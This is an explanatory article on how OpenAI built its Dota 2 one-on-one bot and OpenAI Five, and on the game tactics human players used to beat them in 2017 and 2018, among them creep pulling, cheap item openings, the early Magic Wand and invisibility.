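# How players beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots in 2017 and 2019

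## Dota 2 and how the two bots were built

Dota 2 is a team video game that the American company Valve released in 2013. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, began training programs to play it in the winter of 2016, and twice let the public try to beat them. The one-on-one bot, which controlled a single character against a single opponent, played visitors at The International, the game's yearly world championship, in August 2017. OpenAI Five, which played as a full team of five, faced anyone who signed up for the Arena, an online event held on 18–21 April 2019. Both bots also beat world champions. Some visitors beat the one-on-one bot with a few repeatable tricks. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five lost 42 of its 7,257 competitive games in the Arena. How people won depends on some particular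 rules of the game.

### The rules

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, for the whole game, and each hero has its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the other's Ancient, the main building in its base. Kills and gold matter only because they help a team do this, so a team can lose most of the fights for forty minutes and still win.

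Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases. Every 30 seconds, each base sends a wave of creeps down each lane. Creeps are small computer-controlled soldiers that walk towards the enemy Ancient and attack what they meet. Each of the first waves has three creeps that fight at close range and one that shoots. If no hero interferes, the two waves meet somewhere in the middle and gradually kill each other. Players cannot command the creeps, but they can kill the enemy's, stand in the way of their own, or provoke enemy creeps into chasing them.

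Towers guard the lanes and shoot at enemies in range. Each side has three per lane, numbered from the outermost (tier 1) to the one at the edge of the base (tier 3), and two more (tier 4) next to the Ancient. A team has to destroy a lane's towers in order. Each tier 3 tower has barracks behind it, and destroying them makes the attackers' creeps in that lane stronger.

Buildings from tier 2 inwards have backdoor protection, which means they take much less damage and regain lost health while no attacking creeps are near. According to Dota 2 Wiki's *Effigy buildings*, the protection switches off when an enemy lane creep comes within a set distance. Each tier 2 tower loses its protection separately, but all the buildings in the base lose theirs together when creeps get close to the base. A lone hero therefore needs a creep wave nearby to destroy these buildings, and defenders can save a building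 by killing the wave before it arrives.

Heroes grow stronger during the game by gaining experience, which raises their level and improves their abilities. They also earn gold by killing enemy heroes and creeps and destroying enemy buildings. Only the hero who lands the killing blow on a creep (the last hit) gets the gold for it. A player can also finish off a friendly creep to deny the opponent part of the experience. Players spend gold on items that can, for example, heal a hero, add damage or increase speed. An unarmed courier carries items from the shop to the hero. A dead hero comes back after a wait, or at once if the player pays for a "buyback".

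Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and a "fog of war" hides the rest. Players can plant wards, small objects that reveal the area around them. Some heroes and items grant invisibility. An invisible hero can walk past an opponent unnoticed unless that opponent has bought an item that reveals invisible heroes.

Before the game, the teams choose their heroes in a draft. In professional play they take turns, and no hero can appear twice. Some heroes are strong against particular others, so a good draft gives a team a big advantage.

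Dota 2 measures a player's skill with a number called matchmaking rating, or MMR. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) puts 15% of players below 1,500, 58% below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500. The professionals OpenAI invited that summer ranged from about 6,200 to 10,000.

### One against one

Players also hold duels, usually in the middle lane. The winner is whoever first kills the opponent twice or destroys the opponent's first tower. According to Guinness World Records, in *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion under standard tournament rules*, if the duel is still undecided after ten minutes, the player with more kills wins, and last hits plus denies break a tie. The rules also forbid several items that restore health or mana (the energy that abilities use), and players may not collect runes (temporary power-ups that appear on the map) or hunt the neutral creatures that live between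 the lanes.

A player loses a duel by dying twice or losing one tower, whereas a five-player team can recover from losing all its outer towers and a dozen lives. In OpenAI's duels, both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend, who hits hard and dies easily. Its main weapon is the "raze", a blast that lands at a fixed distance in front of it.

### Learning by self-play

OpenAI first tried to write a bot by hand. *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (Peng, 2018) recounts that by early 2017 this bot could beat amateurs, but its developers could not see how to script one that played at a professional level. They switched to reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and is adjusted slightly to make better-rewarded actions more likely. The rule that maps the bot's observations to its next action is its policy. In both bots the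 policy was a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random.

The practice games came from self-play, in which the bot played against copies of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the learner and improves along with it, so the bot's skill isn't limited by a fixed set of human games. Neither bot learned by imitating human games, and neither searched through possible future moves as a chess program does. OpenAI (2018) describes how OpenAI Five's play developed. In the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours of training, they were keeping to lanes and collecting gold, and after several days they showed basic human strategies, such as moving heroes between lanes to gain a local advantage. They took longer to learn to attack with all five heroes together.

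In self-play, a bot that trains only against its latest version needs only the narrow set of strategies that beat that version, and it can forget how to handle others. OpenAI calls this known problem strategy collapse. To prevent it, OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions.

When the current bot played a past version of itself, the chance of drawing version $i$ was proportional to $e^{q_i}$, where $q_i$ was that version's quality score. A new version entered the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. Whenever the current bot beat version $i$, $q_i$ fell by $\eta/(Np_i)$, where $N$ is the number of versions in the pool, $p_i$ is the chance of drawing version $i$, and $\eta$ is a constant of 0.01. When the past version won, its score did not change. The current bot therefore played less and less against versions it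 always beat, and kept playing those that could still beat it.

### The one-on-one bot

The one-on-one bot got its information from the interface that Valve provides for writing bots, not from the screen. This interface gave it facts about the heroes, the creeps, the courier and the terrain near its own hero. OpenAI says these are designed to be the same facts a human can see. The bot took ordinary actions, such as moving to a place, attacking a unit or using an item, about as often as a person would. It reacted in 67 milliseconds, while a typical human takes about 250 to react to something seen.

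The bot earned reward for winning and for simpler things that tend to go with winning, such as health, last hits and kills. Researchers call this a shaped reward, and it mostly speeds up learning. When OpenAI trained a version rewarded only for winning or losing, learning took about ten times as long and levelled off at a semi-professional standard, below the best bot.

OpenAI chose the bot's item builds (sets of items to buy in a given order). It wrote a whitelist of a few dozen builds for training and picked one for matches. During the week of The International, OpenAI added a build that a professional had used to beat an early version of the bot.

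The other part was the "creep block", which OpenAI trained separately with its own reward. In the first half-minute of a duel, before the players meet, good players walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down. The two waves then meet closer to the blocker's own tower, so the opponent has to come further forward to fight. OpenAI also combined two versions of the bot more crudely for one day of the tournament week, when Monday's version played the first creep wave and a newer one played the rest of the game.

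The bot improved quickly. In early June 2017 it beat a tester with an MMR of 1,500, and on 8 July it narrowly won for the first time against a semi-professional with an MMR of 7,500. Part of the improvement came from randomly varying the training games, an idea from an earlier exercise in which the bot had to chase and kill a human-controlled hero on a circular island. The bot kept failing because, one of the researchers told Peng, people moved in ways it had not met in training. The team began to vary the heroes' speed at random and make them freeze occasionally, and the bot started to win. For the duels, OpenAI varied health, speed and starting level in the same way. When one test player was consistently beating the duelling bot, OpenAI increased the variation and the player started to lose.

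### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five applied the same idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI (2018) put the training of the one-on-one bot at 8 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. By the time OpenAI Five met the world champions, it had used about 770. Its training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and, according to OpenAI (2019), covered about 45,000 years of play. During those ten months, Valve changed the game and OpenAI extended the bot many times. Retraining from scratch each time would have cost too much, so the team carried the trained network over from one version to the next more than twenty times. The last change, to a new release of Dota 2, came eight days before the championship match.

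OpenAI Five ran five identical copies of one network, one per hero. The network has about 159 million parameters, most of them in a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information forward from moment to moment. Each copy kept its own memory and received nearly the same input as the others, plus a marker for the hero it controlled. The copies could not send each other messages.

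The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a typical game. For each decision, a copy of the network received around 16,000 values. Most described the units on the map, up to 189 at a time, including each one's position, the direction it faced, its health over the last 16 steps, and what it was attacking. The input left out units hidden in the fog, except for enemy heroes seen earlier, which stayed on the list with their last known values and the time since they were last seen. Berner and colleagues took care to include only information a human could find, but a human has to click around for much of it, while the network received it all at once. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, which is not extraordinary.

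An action consisted of a type (move, attack, cast a particular spell) and, where needed, a target unit or a spot on a small grid. Each decision had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

The reward was again a shaped one, and OpenAI set the amounts by hand at the start of the project. Some of them, from the list that Berner and colleagues give:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
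|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tier 1 tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tier 3 tower | 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who died |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | the hero who gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the killer |

The last row deducts reward for a kill because a kill also brings a good deal of gold and experience, both of which are rewarded, and the total would otherwise get too large.

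OpenAI also reduced each hero's reward by the average of the enemy heroes' rewards, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. It shrank all rewards except the one for winning as the game went on, multiplying them by $0.6^{T/10}$ after $T$ minutes, because heroes become so powerful that they would otherwise collect most of their reward late in the game. In the table, a barracks is worth more than victory, but half an hour into a game it was worth $6 \times 0.6^3$, or about 1.3, while victory was still worth 5.

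The third correction was "team spirit", a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1. A hero whose own reward was $\rho_i$, in a team with average reward $\bar{\rho}$, received

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}.$$

At $\tau = 0$ each hero receives only its own reward, and at $\tau = 1$ all five share their rewards equally. OpenAI started with a low $\tau$ so that each hero got a clear signal about its own mistakes, then raised it to 1 during training.

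OpenAI also lengthened the bot's time horizon, which determines how much weight it gives to distant rewards. With a horizon of $H$ seconds, a reward $t$ seconds away counts for roughly $e^{-t/H}$ of its full value. A tower that would fall in five minutes counted for less than 1% of its full value at the initial horizon of 60 seconds, and about 70% at the final horizon of 840 seconds.

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. Both it and its opponents had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes: Axe, Crystal Maiden, Death Prophet, Earthshaker, Gyrocopter, Lion, Necrophos, Queen of Pain, Razor, Riki, Shadow Fiend, Slark, Sniper, Sven, Tidehunter, Viper and Witch Doctor. The matches also excluded every item or rune that lets a player control several units at once by summoning creatures or making illusions, which are copies of a hero. Its first matches, in June 2018, had banned invisibility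 items and wards and given both teams the same five heroes, but those restrictions were gone by 2019.

### What OpenAI wrote by hand, and what it varied

Several decisions that a human player makes never reached the network. Simple rules, the scripted components, took care of them:

- the order in which a hero improves its abilities, which followed a fixed list for each hero;
- the purchase of items, again from a fixed list, plus a rule that restocked healing supplies and other consumables until a certain point in the game;
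- the choice of which items to keep ready for use and which to leave in reserve, where the rule roughly kept the most valuable ones at hand;
- the courier.

Berner and colleagues say that most of the scripts remained for historical reasons. The network controlled very little at first, and OpenAI handed over one decision at a time. Buyback, for instance, moved from a script to the network in December 2018. Each transfer took engineering work and carried some risk, since the network might quickly learn never to use the new action. Once the bot was beating the best humans, the team saw no reason to continue, though they think it would have played better without the scripts.

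OpenAI Five drafted its heroes using a conventional program and an estimate learned in training. It always received random heroes in training, so it never practised choosing them, but it did learn to estimate its chance of winning from any position, including the first seconds of a game, when little but the line-ups differs. OpenAI computed this estimate for all 4,900,896 ways to fill two teams from 17 heroes. At each turn of the draft, the program picked the hero that gave OpenAI Five the best estimated chance of winning if the opponent made its best replies.

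Random variation in training did a lot of the work that human opponents might have done. OpenAI wanted the bot to meet many kinds of situation before it met people, and it varied:

- the heroes' starting level, gold, armour, speed and similar properties;
- the line-ups on both sides;
- the item and ability lists, so that the bot would face opponents with purchases other than its own;
- the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster whose death earns a team valuable items, because early versions learned to stay away from it and never came back to try;
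- the lanes in which each hero was supposed to stay, with a small penalty for every second elsewhere.

OpenAI added the lane rule because, early on, all five heroes walked down a single lane together and fought whatever they met. A later experiment showed that the rule had made little difference. Human play entered the training only through the item lists. When OpenAI inserted a random item into a list, it drew from the items people usually buy for that hero.

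### Dendi and OG

Each bot became famous through one match. On 11 August 2017, on the main stage of The International in Seattle, the one-on-one bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a Ukrainian professional who had won the tournament in 2011, 2–0. Kotaku's *An AI Is Beating Some Of The Best Dota Players In The World* reports that the bot gained an edge in the first thirty seconds with its creep block and had twice Dendi's last hits by the third minute. Crosbie's *What OpenAI Victory in Dota 2 Means for the Future of eSports* reports that Dendi lost that game by two kills to one, then died within about two minutes of the start of the second and resigned. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five played OG, the reigning world champions, in a best-of-three with a draft from the 17 heroes. It won 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes, and became the first program to beat the world champions of an esport. The Arena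 opened five days later.

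## How players beat the one-on-one bot in 2017

On 11 August 2017, after the one-on-one bot had beaten Dendi on stage, audience members at The International could play against it and try to win by any means they liked. OpenAI says they played more than 1,000 games. In *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a Y Combinator podcast interview from that November, Szymon Sidor, a researcher who worked on the bot, recalled about 50 computers running it and said that the visitors "found all the exploits".

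Valve offered 50 prizes for beating the bot. Each was an "arcana" for Shadow Fiend, a set of graphics that changes how the hero looks but not how it plays. According to htxt (2017), players had claimed all 50 before the night was over. Dot Esports called this impressive because the people who worked out the bot's weaknesses were not professionals.

Neither OpenAI nor Valve published a full record of wins and losses, or said how often each method worked. If every prize went to a different winner, visitors won at least 50 games, or a little under 5% of the total. The real share may be higher, since people may have kept winning after the prizes ran out, but visitors could still have lost most of the games. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* says that players beat the bot "fairly handily" once they had seen its tactics, but gives no figures.

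The visitors could learn from each other, which gave them a big advantage over the professionals who had played the bot earlier in the week. The bot improved only when OpenAI trained it further through self-play and loaded the new version. It didn't learn from the visitors' games, so a trick that worked once would probably work for the next person in the queue.

OpenAI sorted the successful tricks into three groups: creep pulling, an opening that uses two cheap items, and a burst of razes at level 1. A player wins a duel by killing the opponent twice or destroying one tower. Players used creep pulling to take the tower and the other two tricks to get the kills.

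### Creep pulling

Creeps attack nearby enemies, including heroes, and players exploit this on a small scale in every duel. If a player orders an attack on the opposing hero, nearby enemy creeps briefly chase the attacking hero, so the player can draw them to a more convenient spot. According to Dota 2 Wiki's *Version 6.87*, which lists the changes in a 2016 patch, the chase lasts 2.5 seconds and the trick has a cooldown of the same length.

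The bot was good at this. Dot Esports lists it among the skills the bot showed against professionals, and OpenAI's announcement *Dota 2* (2017), published on the day of the Dendi match, says the bot had learned to influence the other player's creeps to its own advantage.

The visitors went between the bot's tier 2 and tier 3 towers instead of meeting it in the middle of the lane. They got its creeps to chase them as soon as the creeps appeared, then returned to do the same with each new wave.

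The numbers in force that August show how quickly this adds up. The first wave leaves each base when the game clock reaches 0:00, as Dota 2 Wiki explains, and another follows every 30 seconds. The middle lane also had an extra creep at the time, which Valve removed later that year in version 7.07 of the game, as Ring, in *4 ways Dota 7.07 will change the pro game*, describes. An early wave in that lane therefore had four melee creeps and one ranged creep. An ideal run would look like this:

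- **0:00.** Five creeps leave each base. The player is already waiting behind the bot's tier 2 tower, gets the bot's five to give chase, and leads them away from the lane. The player's own five walk up the lane, find no enemy creeps in their way, and carry on to the bot's tier 1 tower.
- **0:30.** The player returns for the second wave and now has ten creeps in pursuit. Another five friendly creeps are on their way to the tower.
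- **1:00.** The third wave joins the chase, which makes 15.
- **2:00.** With the fifth wave, 25 creeps are following the player around the map. OpenAI speaks of "dozens".
- **4:00.** Nine waves have left each base. None of the bot's 45 creeps has defended its tower, and all 45 of the player's have marched on it.

In a real game, some of the pursuers would die or go back to their lane, and the player would sometimes miss a wave.

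In a normal duel, the two sides' creeps meet and mostly kill each other, so few of them ever reach a tower. With the bot's creeps gone, every friendly wave gets there and does some damage before it dies. The patch notes for version 7.07 on Dota 2 Wiki give the old values alongside the new, and in August 2017 a tier 1 tower had 1,400 health and 14 armour. Under the formula of the time, that much armour reduced the damage from each attack by

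$$\frac{0.06 \times 14}{1 + 0.06 \times 14} \approx 46\%.$$

The creeps therefore had to deal almost 2,600 points of damage to destroy the tower, leaving aside any other reductions. One wave is unlikely to do that while the tower shoots at it. But the damage adds up across waves, because a tier 1 tower lacks the backdoor protection that lets buildings further back regain health. If each wave dealt, for illustration, 300 points before it died, the ninth wave, which sets out at 4:00, would destroy the tower and win the game. This is what OpenAI means by the tower dying "via attrition".

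This would be a terrible plan against a competent human. A player who spends the game running around the map kills almost no creeps, and so earns very little gold or experience. The opponent could stay at the tower and kill five creeps every half-minute. After a few minutes, the opponent would be several levels ahead and could hunt the player down.

The bot was extremely good at killing creeps, which is the skill this defence needs, but it didn't protect the tower well enough. OpenAI doesn't describe what the bot did instead, and says only that situations very different from those it had seen could still confuse the bot.

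Creep pulling may have won many of the prizes. One winner, who posted on Reddit as menohaxor, said the general strategy was to win by taking the first tower, htxt reports. This is weak evidence of creep pulling, since players can also take a tower in more ordinary ways.

### Orb of Venom and Wind Lace

Other visitors won by buying Orb of Venom and Wind Lace before the first creeps arrived. Orb of Venom adds poison to a hero's attacks, which slows the victim and drains a little health each second. Wind Lace makes its owner move faster. Valve's *The New Journey Begins*, the notes for an earlier patch, lists Wind Lace at 250 gold. SteamDB records that players started with 625 gold until a patch in 2018. A player could therefore afford both items at the start, with little left for healing.

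Speed matters a lot when both sides play the same hero. Every Shadow Fiend had a base speed of 315, so one that ran away normally escaped, because the pursuer had to stop for each attack and fell further behind. Wind Lace made the pursuer faster. Orb of Venom made each hit slow the bot, so the next hit was easier to land.

The orb's poison could also interrupt healing. Some healing items work gradually and stop if the hero takes damage from an enemy player. In August 2017, the poison counted as such damage, so a poisoned hero could lose the rest of its healing even after getting out of range. Valve removed this effect in version 7.07.

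The player therefore bought the two items, attacked the bot at the first chance, and chased it until it died. OpenAI says the player had a big speed advantage at level 1 and got the first kill quickly.

One kill doesn't win a duel, so the player had to use the head start from this one to get another. A hero who died at level 1 was out of the game for eight seconds and then had to travel back to the lane. In the meantime, the player could kill creeps undisturbed. The kill also gave the player at least 100 of the 240 experience needed to reach level 2. At level 3, Shadow Fiend could take a second point in raze, which raised the spell's damage from 100 to 175, so whoever got there first had a much better chance in the next fight.

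The player probably also had to act quickly. Boots of Speed, a basic item that most heroes buy early, added 45 to a hero's speed at the time. Once the bot had a pair, the player could no longer have caught it with Wind Lace alone.

This opening was much closer to normal Dota than creep pulling was. The player's item purchases were unusual, but otherwise they stayed in the lane and tried to kill the bot, as in any duel.

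### Razes at level 1

The remaining method relied on very good aim rather than unusual items or an unusual route. Several players with an MMR between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in a short time.

Shadow Fiend has three razes, which land at short, medium and long distances in front of it, and it can use all three from level 1. In August 2017 each hit did 100 damage before the target's magic resistance, so three hits did at most 300 and five did at most 500. The players who needed only three hits had presumably also done a good deal of damage with ordinary attacks. Valve later changed the ability so that each hit in a row does more damage than the last.

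Landing even three razes is hard, because a player can't click on the target. Each blast lands in the direction the hero is facing, after a short wind-up that gives the bot a moment to move away. The player has to judge the distance by eye, turn the hero, choose the right raze and guess where the bot will be when the blast lands.

The bot had an advantage in aiming. Andreas Theodorou, a games researcher at the University of Bath and an experienced Dota player, points out in The Verge's *Did Elon Musk’s AI champ destroy humans at video games?* that the programming interface supplied exact distances, which people have to learn by trial and error. The bot had also learned to start an attack and cancel it at the last moment, which made its opponent dodge unnecessarily.

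The visitors who managed this were very strong players. Blitz, a former professional who had lost 3–0 to the bot that Monday, had an MMR of 6,200, and Dendi's was 7,300. As with the two cheap items, they still needed a second kill to win.

OpenAI counts the level-1 raze among the exploits, but doesn't say what the bot was doing wrong. The raze looks less like a trick than the other two, because a player who outaims the bot in the first minute has mostly played better.

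Some people later improved against the bot through practice alone. OpenAI let some professionals play it in the months after the tournament. By November, one who had played hundreds of games was winning 20% of the time by the estimate of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, or 30% by Sidor's. Sidor said this player had become about as good as the bot at what the bot did, and had not found strategies to exploit.

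During the tournament week, OpenAI's semi-professional tester played a duel against Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, and was behind for the whole game. As a last resort, the tester copied a strategy that the bot had kept using in their practice games, which was to use all three razes to drive the opponent away from the tower, heal, and go in for the kill. The strategy worked, and Arteezy said afterwards that only one professional had ever used it against him.

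### What the professionals found first

The bot had already lost a few games before the public got to play it. During the week of The International, Valve brought professionals to a locker room in the basement of the arena, where OpenAI's team had set up the bot behind a black cloth. On Monday 7 August, it beat Blitz and another strong player, CC&C, 3–0 each. It also won its first two games against Pajkatt, a professional with an MMR of 8,500, but lost the third.

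One player beat the bot with a Magic Wand, an item that gains a charge when a nearby enemy uses an ability in view of its owner, who can spend all the charges at once to restore health and mana. Shadow Fiend relies on its raze abilities, so a wand charges quickly against it. At that time a wand cost 465 gold, most of what a player starts with, and the bot had never played a game in which anyone bought one early.

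Pajkatt let the charges build up and then baited the bot into a fight that it seemed likely to win. When the bot attacked, he survived by using the wand and some Faerie Fires, which also heal instantly. OpenAI and Brockman say that the bot was very good at predicting who would win a fight. It misjudged this one because Pajkatt had far more health in reserve than any opponent it had faced in training. Brockman thought that Pajkatt had noticed this gap in its training and tested it on purpose.

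OpenAI fixed this the same night by adding the early wand to its whitelist of item builds. Copies of the bot then sometimes picked that build in training games, so the bot played both with it and against it. The team also found that the bot could not see when an opponent was teleporting, although a human can see this on the screen. According to Sidor, the work took until 11 on Tuesday morning, when training resumed.

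On Monday the bot had never faced an early wand. By Thursday, after about two days of further training, it was handling wands in a way that its developers didn't understand. SumaiL, whom OpenAI called the top one-on-one player in the world, pointed out that it had learned to cast razes from places where its opponent couldn't see it. The developers then discovered that a wand gains no charge from an ability its owner doesn't see, so casting from out of sight kept the opponent's wand empty.

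The new training led the bot to take a lot of needless damage from the first creep wave. The semi-professional tester tried this version at about 1 pm on Wednesday, three hours before Arteezy was due, and called it completely broken. The tester ran in to kill the bot to show how easily it could be punished for taking so much damage, but lost five games in a row this way before working out what to do.

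The bot had learned to bait opponents by letting its health drop so that they would come forward to finish it off. When they did, it turned around and won the fight. OpenAI had never directly rewarded baiting. The bot developed the habit because it worked against copies of itself in training. Brockman considered it a bad strategy against a very good player, who can decline the fight and keep the health advantage the bot has given away.

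For Arteezy's first games, OpenAI avoided the problem by combining two versions of the bot: Monday's version played the first wave, and the new version played the rest. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training the new version, and after three more hours of self-play it had learned to respond to baiting by playing properly and not taking the bait. Arteezy lost to both the combined bot and the retrained one, 10–0 over the day.

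OpenAI didn't have to add anything to the training to get rid of the baiting. Every copy of the bot could both set the trap and refuse it, so as soon as baiting became common, copies gained an advantage by refusing it. But the copies couldn't have learned to buy a wand early however long they trained, because that wasn't on the list of purchases they could make. OpenAI needed a human to show it that the option was missing.

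### SumaiL and the word "undefeated"

All of the bot's Monday opponents had predicted that SumaiL would work out how to beat it, and Arteezy said the same on Wednesday. On Thursday SumaiL lost 6–0 to the newest version (Brockman remembered the score as 5–0) and called it unbeatable. SumaiL then played Wednesday's version and won two games out of three.

In the day between these two versions, OpenAI had improved the creep block and trained the bot further. Together, the changes raised its score by three points on TrueSkill, a rating that OpenAI calculated from games between different versions of the bot. One more day of training may have turned a bot that SumaiL could beat into one that he couldn't, but he played the older version after six games of practice against the newer one. Three games are also too few to show much about who is better.

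OpenAI mentioned none of this in its announcement on Friday. It said the bot had been "undefeated against many top professionals" over the past week, and named SumaiL and Arteezy. Its longer account, published five days later, lists Pajkatt's win and SumaiL's two wins.

The word "undefeated" isn't exactly false, but few readers would guess from it that professionals had won three games against the bot that week. Pajkatt won one game but lost his series 2–1. SumaiL, who is named in the same sentence as "undefeated", won the other two against a version that OpenAI had already replaced.

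### A trick that failed, and the way to five against five

Strange tactics didn't always beat the bot. SirActionSlacks, a Dota 2 commentator, tried to distract it with a "courier rush", sending couriers at it. Couriers cost 100 gold each at the time, so a player's starting gold could have bought six. OpenAI reports only that the strategy didn't work.

The rules of the duel may explain why. A player wins by getting two kills or destroying a tower, and a crowd of couriers doesn't help with either, so that plan could work only if the bot reacted badly to seeing them. With creep pulling, the player's creeps were hitting the tower the whole time, so the bot had to respond or lose.

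Theodorou took the public's wins as a sign that the bot was inflexible. He thought the players had beaten it with offbeat strategies that wouldn't have troubled a human. Brockman replied that the bot wouldn't fall for these strategies again once it had learned them. The wand example partly supports Brockman, but OpenAI's developers needed a night's work and a day or two of training to fix that one weakness, whereas a human who lost a tower to creep pulling could try something else in the next game.

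OpenAI wrote that it could fix the visitors' exploits much as it had fixed the early wand. This is plausible for Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, because the team could add the two items to the whitelist as another build. Creep pulling would probably have been harder to fix because it doesn't depend on an item, so OpenAI would have had to find some other way to make copies of the bot do it to each other in training. OpenAI did not say it had made these fixes, and the team was already concentrating on the five-player game.

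OpenAI said such tactics "aren't exploits at all" in the full five-against-five game. Sidor called that game "one giant exploit", because a team tries to be where its opponents don't expect it. Going behind the enemy towers and leading the creeps away is a loophole in a duel, but the five players on a team do this sort of thing all the time in a full game. OpenAI concluded that its next bot would have to cope with "totally weird and wacky situations" that it had never encountered.

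## What teams tried against OpenAI Five before the Arena

OpenAI Five played its first strong team on 5 August 2018, in a best-of-three in San Francisco that OpenAI called the Benchmark. Its opponents were Capitalist, Fogged, Merlini, MoonMeander and Blitz, who had lost to the one-on-one bot a year earlier. All five ranked in the top 0.05% of Dota 2 players, and four had played professionally. MoonMeander expected OpenAI Five to have better reflexes and aim. According to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, he thought the humans would have to use the fog, items and abilities in unexpected ways.

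They had some success with this but lost the first two games, both in under 25 minutes. OpenAI Five attacked early and rarely hesitated. Merlini recalled its heroes chasing him under his own tower as the first creeps arrived, which is uncommon in games between humans.

### The game that the audience drafted

For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose OpenAI Five's heroes. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* describes the audience's picks as a greedy line-up of only "cores", heroes who need a lot of gold before they become useful. A normal team has two or three cores, and the other heroes protect them early on. OpenAI reports that the bot estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began. The estimate peaked at 17%, and the bot lost after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

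A tactical trick like creep pulling works because the bot responds badly to something its opponent does, and a competent human in the same position could stop it. A bad draft is a different kind of weakness because it would handicap any team, even one with no blind spots. The 2.9% estimate came from self-play, so it was roughly how often those heroes would win if both sides played equally well.

Opponents also can't normally choose the other team's heroes. OpenAI Five gained an advantage when it drafted for itself. After the first draft of the day, it estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although the human observers thought the line-ups were about even.

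In the third game, people saw how OpenAI Five played from behind. gwern, a pseudonymous writer following the matches on Reddit, noted that many viewers had seen it make outright errors and struggle to form a coherent plan in the middle and late game. gwern suspected that it had learned the early game much better than the rest. If so, a human team might win by surviving the first rush and building an advantage for later.

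### Walls, wards and invisible heroes

In the second game, the humans found several things that OpenAI Five handled badly. One was the hero Earthshaker's Fissure ability, which raises a temporary wall. When a well-timed Fissure blocked the path of one of OpenAI Five's heroes, the hero stood still and didn't try to escape.

Berner and colleagues later confirmed that the bot had trouble with the geometry of Earthshaker's Fissure. In training, it did worse with Earthshaker than with other heroes, so it rated the hero poorly. Because its own Earthshakers were weak, it probably also got little practice against Fissures as good as a professional's.

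OpenAI Five also handled invisibility poorly. PC Gamer reports that human players escaped several fights by turning invisible, and it did little to stop them. Some of the teams that won in the Arena the following April relied on invisibility too.

The bot also put wards in places where they revealed nothing useful. OpenAI had already found one cause. At first, a single output of the network chose both where a hero moved and where it placed a ward. Heroes often dropped wards in the direction they seemed to be walking, and OpenAI suspected that the output had mostly specialised in movement. OpenAI split the output into two copies that could learn separately. But later that month, gabhernandez still saw many wards in questionable places (*Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity*, 2018).

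Lack of practice may explain some of this, because OpenAI Five had trained with wards and invisibility items for two months at most.

It is hard to tell how much these mistakes mattered. In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Brockman warned against blaming a loss on whatever looked strange. He recalled a semi-professional who kept beating an early one-on-one bot and blamed its losses on its odd habits. A week later the bot beat this player and never lost to them again, though it still had the same habits. Brockman concluded that the habits hadn't mattered, because training would otherwise have removed them.

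This is a good reason to doubt that every odd move is a weakness, but Brockman's conclusion is too strong. Self-play removes a bad habit only if copies of the bot punish it. The visitors who beat the one-on-one bot with creep pulling exploited a mistake that its copies did not punish enough.

### Losing the long games

Four days after the Benchmark, OpenAI Five played Team Secret, one of the best professional teams in the world, in private. It won the first game in 17 minutes while Secret were still adjusting to its style, then lost the next two. On 22 and 23 August, it played on the main stage of The International in Vancouver and lost both games. Berner and colleagues list the length of each game:

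| Date in 2018 | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Benchmark team | Won | 21:38 |
| 5 August | Benchmark team | Won | 24:56 |
| 5 August | Benchmark team | Lost (audience's draft) | 35:47 |
| 9 August | Team Secret | Won | 17:00 |
| 9 August | Team Secret | Lost | 48:46 |
| 9 August | Team Secret | Lost | 38:55 |
| 22 August | paiN Gaming | Lost | 52:29 |
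| 23 August | Chinese veterans | Lost | 45:44 |

OpenAI Five won the three games that ended within 25 minutes and lost the five longer ones. The gap is partly an artefact, because the humans surrendered in all three short games, whereas OpenAI Five always played until it lost its Ancient. But Berner and colleagues describe the same pattern. Early versions went for big team fights and put off collecting gold. They won quickly if the fights went well, but if the other team avoided fighting early on, the bots fell far behind and had no way to recover.

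paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team that had already gone out of the tournament, won without getting the better of most fights. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) reports that OpenAI Five had more kills, and about a third of the way through it was also collecting more gold. But its towers kept falling. Its heroes hung around outside Roshan's lair, which left paiN free to attack buildings elsewhere. In the last fight, paiN killed all five heroes and then destroyed the undefended Ancient.

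OpenAI Five also wasted some of its strongest abilities. Mike Cook, an AI researcher whose live comments gwern collected, saw the bots' Death Prophet cast her most important spell with no enemies nearby. Cook thought the bots were "bad at the big decisions" but precise in small ones.

The next day's opponents were Chinese veterans, three of whom had once played on the same team. OpenAI Five led 9–4 in kills early on, but the teams were about even at 23 minutes, according to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018). The humans then collected far more gold, bought better items and started winning the fights.

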